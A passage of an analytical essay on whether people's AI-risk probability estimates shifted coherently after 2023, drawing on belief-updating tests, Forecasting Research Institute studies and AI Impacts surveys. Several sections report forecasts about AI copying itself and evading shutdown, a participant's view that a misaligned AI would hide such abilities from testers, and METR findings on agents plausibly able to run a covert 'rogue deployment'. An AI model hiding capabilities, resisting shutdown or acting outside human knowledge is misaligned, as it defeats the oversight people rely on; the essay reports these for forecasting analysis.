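Augenblick and Rabin think ordinary amounts of noise in reported probabilities have little effect on measured movement. They simulated Bayesians who started at 50%, received 20 pieces of evidence and then learned the answer. When 95% of the reports at a credence of 50% fell within a range 10 points wide, measured movement was 2.2% too high. With a 20-point range, it was 8.4% too high. In the same simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% had almost no effect, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised movement by about 9%. The effect of rounding varied erratically with the details,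 however.

These reassuring results depend on people learning the answer, which makes the total uncertainty reduction large compared with the noise. People estimating AI risk have not learned the answer, so the uncertainty reduction can be close to zero or negative, and noise may be most of what the test measures. The usual practice of expressing the excess as a percentage of the uncertainty reduction therefore makes no sense here. In the example, the movement is −32% of the uncertainty reduction.

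It isn't always clear what should count as noise. Carlsmith's outlook varies from day to day. If he is only reporting a steady opinion imprecisely, the excess movement in his stated probabilities is measurement error. But if his credence itself changes with his mood, he is changing his mind without learning anything, which is what the test is supposed to detect.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

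An older test avoids the problem with 50%. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Successive revisions of an efficient forecast should be uncorrelated. If a rise tends to follow a rise, the forecaster is reacting too slowly and should have made the second rise along with the first. If a fall tends to follow a rise, the forecaster is overreacting and then correcting.

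The martingale property also implies that the product of two successive revisions averages zero, because the second revision averages zero whatever the first was. The table compares this product with the excess movement for a person who went from 2% to 20%, using several possible values for their third estimate.

| Third figure | Total excess movement | Product of the two revisions |
|---|---|---|
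| 2% | 0.0648 | −0.0324 |
| 10% | 0.1128 | −0.0180 |
| 15% | 0.1428 | −0.0090 |
| 20% | 0.1728 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.2328 | 0.0180 |

The movement test shows an excess in every row, with the smallest for the person who reversed the entire rise in their estimate. The product is negative for the people who lowered their estimates after raising them and positive for the one who kept raising theirs, so at least its sign is right.

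Augenblick and Rabin say that a test of this kind is probably more powerful when people overreact to news and correct the overreaction in the next period, which is the error many people suspect occurred in 2023. Their own test is better at detecting persistent errors. Someone who always overreacts, for example, doesn't reliably reverse their last change, so a test that looks for reversals often misses them. In one set of simulations, each with 100 series of credences, Augenblick and Rabin's test detected persistent overreaction 62% of the time and persistent underreaction 63% of the time. The best version of the correlation test detected each 14% of the time.

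They also tried the simplest test, which checks whether the average change is zero. It hardly ever detected the overreaction. But when they simulated a person who reasoned well from a bad prior, 60% instead of the correct 50%, this test detected the error 52% of the time with 100 series, while the movement test detected it about as often as it gave false positives. If the people who were late to worry about AI had merely started with priors that were too low, their average change would be the measure to examine, although one common shock could produce the same average.

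Noise also looks like overreaction in the correlation test. If somebody's 2023 figure was 5 points too high by accident, the error raises the revision to that figure by 5 points and lowers the next revision by 5 points. With the same independent errors as before, noise adds −σ² to the expected product of two neighbouring revisions. For a standard deviation of 5 points, that is −0.0025, or more than a quarter of the product for the person who went from 20% to 15%.

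The result also depends on how quickly people correct themselves. Suppose someone's estimate jumps by 15 points and then falls by one point at a time to where it started. In squared percentage points, the product of the jump and the first fall is −15, and each of the 14 pairs of consecutive falls has a product of 1. The total is −1, so the overreaction almost disappears from the result. If the same person had given only three figures, at the start, the peak and the end, the product would have been −225. The movement test doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each credence with 50% and not with the previous change.

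The test for correlation between successive revisions needs at least three estimates from each person. Someone who gave one estimate in 2021 and another in 2023 has made only one revision, so there is no second revision to compare it with. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, shows how to increase statistical power with short series by pooling them across different events. Researchers studying AI risk can pool across people but not across events, because all the estimates concern the same event.

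### What the tests found in other fields

Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so a forecaster who had just raised a number would probably raise it again. In the earlier *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf looked at about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. Most of these forecasters were professionals, who may face the same social barriers to changing their minds as people with a public p(doom).

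The movement test gave a different result for amateurs. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Noise could account for this only if a forecaster with a credence of 50% typically misstated it by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among those who forecast most often, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second.

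Betting markets did much better. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during nearly 300,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, but only 1.2% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. A baseball website that calculates each team's chance of winning from similar past games moved about 7% too little. Its probabilities are well calibrated by design, which shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent.

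The volunteers' 20% is hard to reconcile with a finding by Atanasov and colleagues, from the same forecasting tournament, that most people would have been more accurate if they had made larger changes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) offer a way to reconcile the two results. They argue that people can usually tell which direction a piece of news should move their estimate but are unsure how strong the evidence is, so they treat it as having roughly medium strength and therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

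In their main experiment, 500 people saw one card from either a green deck, which had more spades, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds. They then estimated the chance that it came from each. When the decks were nearly identical, so that the card meant very little, people treated it as about twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as weaker than it was. If S is the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, their average perception was close to

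0.88 × S^0.76

The formula can be applied, with some caution, to the earlier examples. The person who thought GPT-4 twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe would treat it as 1.95 times as likely and go from 10% to 17.8%, which is almost exactly right. Hendrycks's reported move from 20% to 80% required evidence of 16 to 1. A typical participant would treat that evidence as less than 7 to 1 and go from 20% to only about 63%.

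Small pieces of news have the opposite effect, making people overreact. Ten independent items, each 1.1 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, should together raise a person's estimate from 10% to 22%. Someone who applied the formula to each item in turn would reach 33%. Whether people overreacted in 2023 may therefore depend on whether they responded to one or two big events or to a daily stream of minor ones. This arithmetic may exaggerate the difference, because Augenblick and colleagues found in an earlier version of the study that people who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than a single card carrying the same total information.

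The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. Basketball fans who followed an imaginary game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Betting prices moved too much early in real games and too little near the end, so the near-equality for whole games hides two errors that partly cancel. Augenblick and colleagues also studied bets on the level of the American stock market. Prices moved too much until about ten days before the outcome. After that, they moved about as much as uncertainty fell, or less. A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 is very far from its outcome, so if this pattern holds, people's answers should move too much.

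The comparison has weak points. Augenblick and colleagues could not observe how strong each piece of market news was, so they used the time remaining as a proxy, and they acknowledge that other errors could also make prices move too much. Their explanation also assumes that people know which direction the evidence points, as they do when a team scores a basket, whereas people disagreed even about whether GPT-4 was evidence of higher or lower risk.

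A survey of American workers is closer to the AI data, because each person answered only two or three times and the analysis left out the eventual outcome. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, studied 2,459 people who gave probabilities for the best wage offer they might receive in the next four months. Movement was 518% of the uncertainty reduction. Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that noise alone can't explain such a large excess, but they note that a Bayesian with a mistaken prior can also fail the test. Each survey also asked about a new four-month period, so part of the movement may reflect the change in the question, as it can with AI forecasts for the next ten years.

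Two other studies suggest that the kind of question affects whether people underreact or overreact to information. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when asked to work out the hidden state of affairs and overreacted when asked to forecast what would happen next. A p(doom) is a forecast, but people often reach it by first deciding how capable AI has become, which is closer to working out a hidden state. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model in which people overreact when a situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, and both conditions apply to AI risk.

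GPT-4 was strong evidence of how quickly AI was improving and much weaker evidence of whether advanced AI would be catastrophic. If people responded to it as these participants responded to cards and baskets, they didn't bring their dates for human-level AI forward enough, and they raised their estimates of the danger from such AI too much. A single p(doom) depends on both estimates, so the errors could partly cancel in the only number that most people gave.

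## Separating drift from news with forecasts recorded in advance

If someone's estimate of AI risk changed after 2023, they may have been correcting a mistake or responding to news, and the estimates alone rarely show which. People can remove some of this doubt by recording conditional forecasts beforehand, which are the probabilities they would give if a particular event happened. Once the outcome is clear, anyone can compare the person's new estimate with the recorded one.

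Suppose somebody puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and is waiting for a piece of good news that has a 20% chance of arriving. If it arrives, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The average is

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

so the person is coherent. If the good news never comes and they later say 30%, the rise needs no further explanation. If they say 45%, about 15 points must have come from something else, such as other news, an overreaction or a poor guess about how they would react.

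In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use these numbers to show how much a typical worried participant could learn by 2030 from the most informative question in their study. The study took place in spring 2023, while many public figures were announcing that they had changed their minds.

### Eight weeks in the spring of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had taken part in its 2022 tournament and put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers, whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below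 one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

From 1 April to 31 May, the participants argued with the other group on an online forum and in regular video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

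Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the attention that AI risk had received since GPT-4 came out. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement that leading figures in AI had just signed. Another went from 25% to 20% because the reaction surprised them by exceeding their "(fairly high) expectations". The third went from 21% to 18% and admitted that they had not really considered regulation before, so their change at least partly corrected an omission in their first estimate.

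The six falls are less suspicious than they may seem. Their chance would have been 1 in 64 if each person had independently been equally likely to move up or down, but three of the six were reacting to the same news, and people who start below 50% should expect small falls more often than rises. The study also began more than two weeks after GPT-4's release, so the first estimates may already have included a reaction to the model.

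Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed theirs only to correct a typo. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so whether the group's estimate went up or down depends on which average one uses. One sceptic raised their estimate partly because they had learned how worried Hinton and other developers were.

Another forecaster applied conservation of expected evidence to their own estimate, without calling it that. They started at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. They then saw about a 50% chance that they would change their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. They concluded that their estimate might be too low and multiplied it by ten.

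This was good reasoning if the other 50% meant no change, because a tenfold rise in half of cases would then have made their average future estimate 5.5 times their present one. By the 1/x bound, a coherent person's estimate can at most double in a rise they give a 50% chance. The sceptic later multiplied the figure by ten again, this time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

### What the participants expected to learn by 2030

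The participants and researchers thought of about 250 developments that might change people's minds. The institute turned the most promising into questions. Participants spent ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. All but one of the questions had a deadline of around 2030. Participants estimated the chance that each event would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did.

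They did not give the risk if the event failed to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it with

P(H | not-E) = [P(H) − P(E) × P(H | E)] ÷ [1 − P(E)]

where H is the catastrophe and E the event. This is the equation for conservation of expected evidence, rearranged. The study therefore assumed that participants obeyed the theorem, and it could detect a violation only when the formula gave an impossible answer.

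Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate such a violation with a forecaster who gives Alice a 1% chance of leaving work on time, a 10% chance of getting out of a meeting by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving on time if she does. The last two numbers imply at least a 5% chance of leaving on time, so the first must be wrong. The institute asked participants who made this kind of mistake to revise their answers. Of 647 sets of forecasts, it dropped six that were still impossible and another seven in which the calculated risk was exactly 0% or 100%.

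The table gives the median answers to six of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
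| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

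The median forecasts for each outcome of an event need not average to the group's overall median, even if every member is coherent. Suppose three people each give an event a 50% chance. The first puts the risk at 0% if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the second puts it at 20% and 0%, and the third says 20% either way. Their overall estimates are 10%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 10%, but the median is 20% whether or not the event happens. A test for drift in recorded forecasts therefore has to check each person separately.

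Both groups expected to learn a lot from people like themselves. The concerned participants would become much less worried if safety researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic would ignore the researchers and pay attention to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that good evidence had appeared.

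The mathematics question already has an answer, since Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, but neither group's median suggests that it would change their risk estimates much. A participant who now cited the solution as a reason for a far higher estimate would probably be departing from what they wrote in 2023.

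### The question about dangerous abilities

The first question in the table is about METR, formerly ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It resolves as "yes" if, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The evidence must come from real conditions or a close simulation.

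Nine of the 11 sceptics would raise their estimates after a yes, and the other two wouldn't change theirs. Among the concerned participants, eight would raise their estimates and three would lower them. The study gives two sets of figures for the typical response. In its main table, the median estimates after a yes are 25% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. An appendix describes median moves from 22.9% to 30.5% for the concerned group and from 0.1% to 0.25% for the sceptics.

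Individual forecasts are more useful here. The names below are the study's aliases. The last column applies each person's recorded forecasts to the case where the question is still open but they have come to think a yes is 50% likely.

| Participant | Risk in 2023 | Chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Risk if a yes becomes 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ume, concerned | 60% | 6% | 3% | 63.6% | 33% |
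| Yael, concerned | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 25% |
| Gus, sceptic | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 0.34% | 2.7% |
| Kim, sceptic | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.015% | 2.5% |

Ume's estimate would fall by almost half on the same news that raised the others. Ume reasoned that a misaligned AI with these abilities would be foolish to reveal them to testers, so a system that demonstrated them would probably be aligned. Kim, who was thinking of an AI that spreads like a virus and nobody can hunt down, had an estimate that would rise more than a hundredfold. That rise would look like panic to anyone who hadn't seen the recorded forecasts.

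News on this question since then includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. METR's president also discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

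METR's conclusion does not amount to a yes, because a "plausible" ability to start a "minimal" deployment inside a company is weaker than a demonstrated ability to survive shutdown attempts in the wild. But the median sceptic's 1% chance of a yes would be hard to defend today. Judging by this question alone, most sceptics should therefore have become more worried by now, according to their own recorded forecasts. Most of the concerned participants should have too, though by a smaller factor, and a few should have become less worried.

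Rosenberg and colleagues found that this question would narrow the disagreement between typical members of the two groups more than any other, but they expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. One such pair was Yael and Blake, a sceptic whose estimate was 0.2%. A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3, and a no would narrow it to 19.2.

The expected narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, because conservation of expected evidence keeps Yael's average estimate unchanged and Blake's would barely move. Blake saw only a 15% chance of a yes, and so should have expected Yael's estimate to fall by nearly two points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a probability between the two. If Yael and Blake still disagree as much in 2030, that won't show that either has ignored the evidence.

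### How reliable the recorded forecasts are

A recorded forecast is only a guess about one's later opinion, and the participants sometimes guessed badly. The median concerned participant expected their risk estimate to be 20% if the US government adopted at least four of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, and about 23% otherwise. But within eight weeks, three members of the group had lowered their estimates because of political and public attention to AI, one of them by half. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent.

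Perhaps these three overreacted to a few weeks of encouraging headlines. They may also have made the mistake Carlsmith illustrated with GPT-6, failing to imagine how they would feel once governments started to respond. A gap between a recorded estimate and a later one shows that something went wrong, but the error could be in the earlier estimate. Public attention and adopted policies are also somewhat different things, so the inconsistency may be smaller than it looks.

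Some answers changed a lot with more thought. One question described two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median risk estimate after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, below their starting point, when they spent an hour. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. If the institute had kept only the quick answers, a participant who lowered their estimate after real disasters might have seemed complacent.

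The wording also allowed two interpretations. Participants could consider only what an event would cause, or everything they would learn from it about the world. For example, new AI regulation might reduce the risk, but it might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough for governments to act. Only the second interpretation works for checking later estimates, because people making those estimates will know about the whole situation. Judging by their comments, most participants used the second interpretation.

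The hardest problem is that several events can happen together. The institute asked about each event separately, and the answers don't determine what people would believe after more than one. Someone who would go from 20% to 30% after either of two events might go to 45% after both, or only to 30% if both events gave the same evidence.

### Slow and rapid progress

A broader condition avoids some of this difficulty because it covers many developments at once. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI catastrophe in two futures. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In the slow future, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid future, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

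The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers. By 2100, the risk was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Suppose an expert held exactly those views and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Their overall estimate would be

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If rapid progress then became certain, the expert's estimate should rise to 10%. That would be two and a half times the earlier estimate without any overreaction, and the expert could have announced the change in advance. The 25% is an assumption, and it leaves out any middle course between slow and rapid progress. The table applies the 25% to all three of the panel's deadlines.

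| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall, with a 25% chance of rapid | Rise if rapid progress is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.31% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 2.5 times |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 4% | 2.5 times |

The 4% describes an imaginary expert and may differ from the panel's true median, for the same reason as in the example with three people. Each real expert has their own view of how likely rapid progress is, and those who expect it may also fear it most.

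Even a broad condition will miss some relevant news. The median expert on the same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. But an expert who found the order reassuring could reasonably have lowered their risk estimate, even though the question they had answered was still unresolved.

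### How surprising the progress was

Whether the news since 2023 could justify a large change also depends on how much of it people expected. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it reached gold-medal level in 2025.

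Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups overestimated this technology, so their low forecasts for AI look like a misjudgement of that field in particular rather than a general scepticism about new technology.

Forecasters did better in the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. Three quarters of the 421 respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

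| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
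| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people had little reason to change their estimates after the results in mathematics and machine-learning research, but they had better reason to become more worried about weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. By the bound on how far one piece of news can raise a credence, someone who had given this a 30% chance could have multiplied their estimate of catastrophe by at most 3.3 on that news alone.

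Three concerned participants in the 2023 study had lowered their estimates because the world seemed to be taking the danger more seriously. If the low public concern that followed was less than these participants had come to expect, they would also have had good reason to raise their estimates part of the way back.

Progress in 2026 has been faster still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. These tasks don't test the physical skills that the panel's rapid future also requires. If the results nevertheless persuaded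 the imaginary expert to raise the chance of that future from 25% to 60%, their estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 should rise from 4% to 6.8%.

Most of the 2023 sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so the speed of AI progress probably surprised them more than it surprised the concerned group. But the median sceptic had recorded a risk of 0.12% whether or not AI learned to write long, bug-free programs by 2030. By that standard, they could be very wrong about what AI would soon be able to do and still have no reason to change their risk estimate. Evidence that AI was escaping human control would give them a reason, and METR's recent findings are much closer to that kind of evidence.

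## What repeated surveys and forecasting panels recorded

The few people who publicly changed their minds about AI risk in 2023 were well known. Thousands of other AI researchers saw the same products that year, and some gave probabilities in surveys both before and after seeing them.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, has the longest series of surveys. It ran them in 2016, from June to August 2022, and in October 2023, each time asking researchers who had published at leading AI venues. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both open letters came out between the last two surveys. If typical researchers reacted as Bengio did, respondents should have been more worried in 2023 than in 2022.

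In the main question, respondents assumed that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

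| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | — | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | — | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

There is no sign here of the 2023 rise. The median stayed where it was and the mean fell by a third.

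The steady median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% and 38% gave it at least 10%, so about a fifth gave something in between, presumably 5% in most cases. The median falls within that group, so it can stay at 5% even if a fair number of respondents change their answers. In 2022 it was close to the group's upper edge. If another two or three respondents in every hundred had answered 10% that year, the median would have been 10%, and the 2023 survey would have shown it falling by half.

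The mean is also better than the median for this test. If every member of a fixed group is coherent, none of them expects their own credence to rise or fall on average, so their expectations about their own credences imply no average change in the group's mean. The same is not true of the median, as the example of three people with different conditional forecasts showed.

### Whether the fall in the mean was real

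The fall in the mean answer from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 is too big to be sampling error. Answers between 0 and 100% with a mean of 14% can't have a standard deviation above 35 points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference is at most 1.6 points, and the fall was about three times that.

But AI Impacts surveyed different groups in the two years, inviting authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider pool probably didn't cause the fall.

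Unfinished surveys may have caused some of it. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried, the 14% was too high. Suppose that all 179 respondents who are missing from the 2022 question would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The mean would then have been

559 × 14% ÷ 738 ≈ 10.6%

which is still above 9%. So dropouts can explain at most 3.4 of the five points, and probably explain much less, since people abandon surveys for many reasons.

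The respondents' mean probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad combined, also fell slightly. If researchers had simply received reassuring news about safety, one would expect the probability of extremely good outcomes to rise. Perhaps a year of using chatbots at work made AI seem more ordinary, and so less likely to lead to either extreme. Carlsmith suspected that he was getting used to AI in much the same way.

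The wording of the question had a larger effect than anything that happened between the two surveys. About half of the 2023 respondents, chosen at random, also gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Such an outcome should count as extremely bad, and the main question assumed that HLMI would exist. Coherent respondents should therefore have a mean at least as high on the main question, unless they expect some weaker AI to end humanity. The mean on the main question was instead seven points lower, and this may be because respondents had to divide 100% among five categories, which left less for the worst one.

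The seven-point gap between two wordings in the same month is larger than the five-point fall between years, so a trend built from answers to different questions is almost useless. Results can differ even when the wording is the same. When another team asked authors from the same two conferences the five-outcome question in 2019, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

### Earlier dates with no greater danger

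The respondents' expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six. They did not become more worried about HLMI, which may seem odd given how much sooner they expected it.

The two results are compatible, because the main question has no deadline and assumes that HLMI will arrive. A researcher who came to expect HLMI sooner, as Bengio did, but changed no other view would give AI Impacts the same answer in both years. The survey could therefore have missed much of the change in the prominent people's views.

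A rough calculation puts the timing back in. The average respondent in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. In 2022, the average respondent gave it 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. Multiplying by the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome gives the risk from machines that arrive by 2047:

2022: 0.33 × 14% ≈ 4.6%

2023: 0.50 × 9% = 4.5%

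The earlier date and the lower conditional risk almost exactly cancel out. If the median of 5% replaces the two means, the same risk rises from about 1.7% to 2.5%. This arithmetic is weak evidence because it ignores the possibility that people who expect HLMI soon may also be more worried about it. But it suggests that the field's estimate rose modestly, if at all, even when the deadline is included.

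Earlier dates should also have raised the conditional risk if fast progress leaves less time for safety work, because machines that arrive in 2047 would then be more dangerous than the same machines in 2060. Many respondents apparently don't believe this. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress while 39% chose faster progress. A group with those opinions can consistently forecast earlier dates without becoming more pessimistic.

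The dates are unreliable because they depend heavily on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave probabilities for set years. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, a gap wider than the 13-year shift. The shift is probably still real, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years that both methods combined gave in 2022. On 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, the average forecast moved only one year earlier.

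### Who answers, and what came later

Critics have mostly attacked the level of these estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

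In her *FAQ* (2025) on the surveys' methods, Grace responds to the charge that people already worried about AI produced the result. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% for extinction or similar. The matching median answers the charge, but it also means that many of the respondents were giving a first guess.

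A constant bias matters less for a test of drift than a changing one. If people like Dietterich decline to take part every year, the survey may still measure the change in the mean correctly, even though the mean itself will be wrong. The publicity of 2023 might have drawn in more people who were already worried, but that would have raised the mean, which fell.

AI Impacts has since published the results of a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, implies that expected dates moved earlier again. The survey's mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome can be compared with the previous figures of 14% and 9%. A return towards 14% would suggest that something about the 2023 survey was unusual, while a figure near 9% would suggest that the drop was lasting.

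Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey gives no probability to compare with earlier estimates. Its result is not directly comparable with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, because the questions differ. A person can also reasonably want to slow down without a high risk estimate, for example at 5%.

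Different people answered nearly identical questions in each of the AI Impacts surveys. The results are good evidence that the typical researcher's view of HLMI did not become more pessimistic in 2023, so at that level there was no jump that could have been an overreaction. They can't show whether any individual's estimates were coherent, because the average could stay steady while thousands of people changed their views in opposite directions.

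### A baseline from before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the AI test score forecasts discussed earlier, also produced careful estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Catastrophe here means AI killing more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, and extinction means a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

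| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

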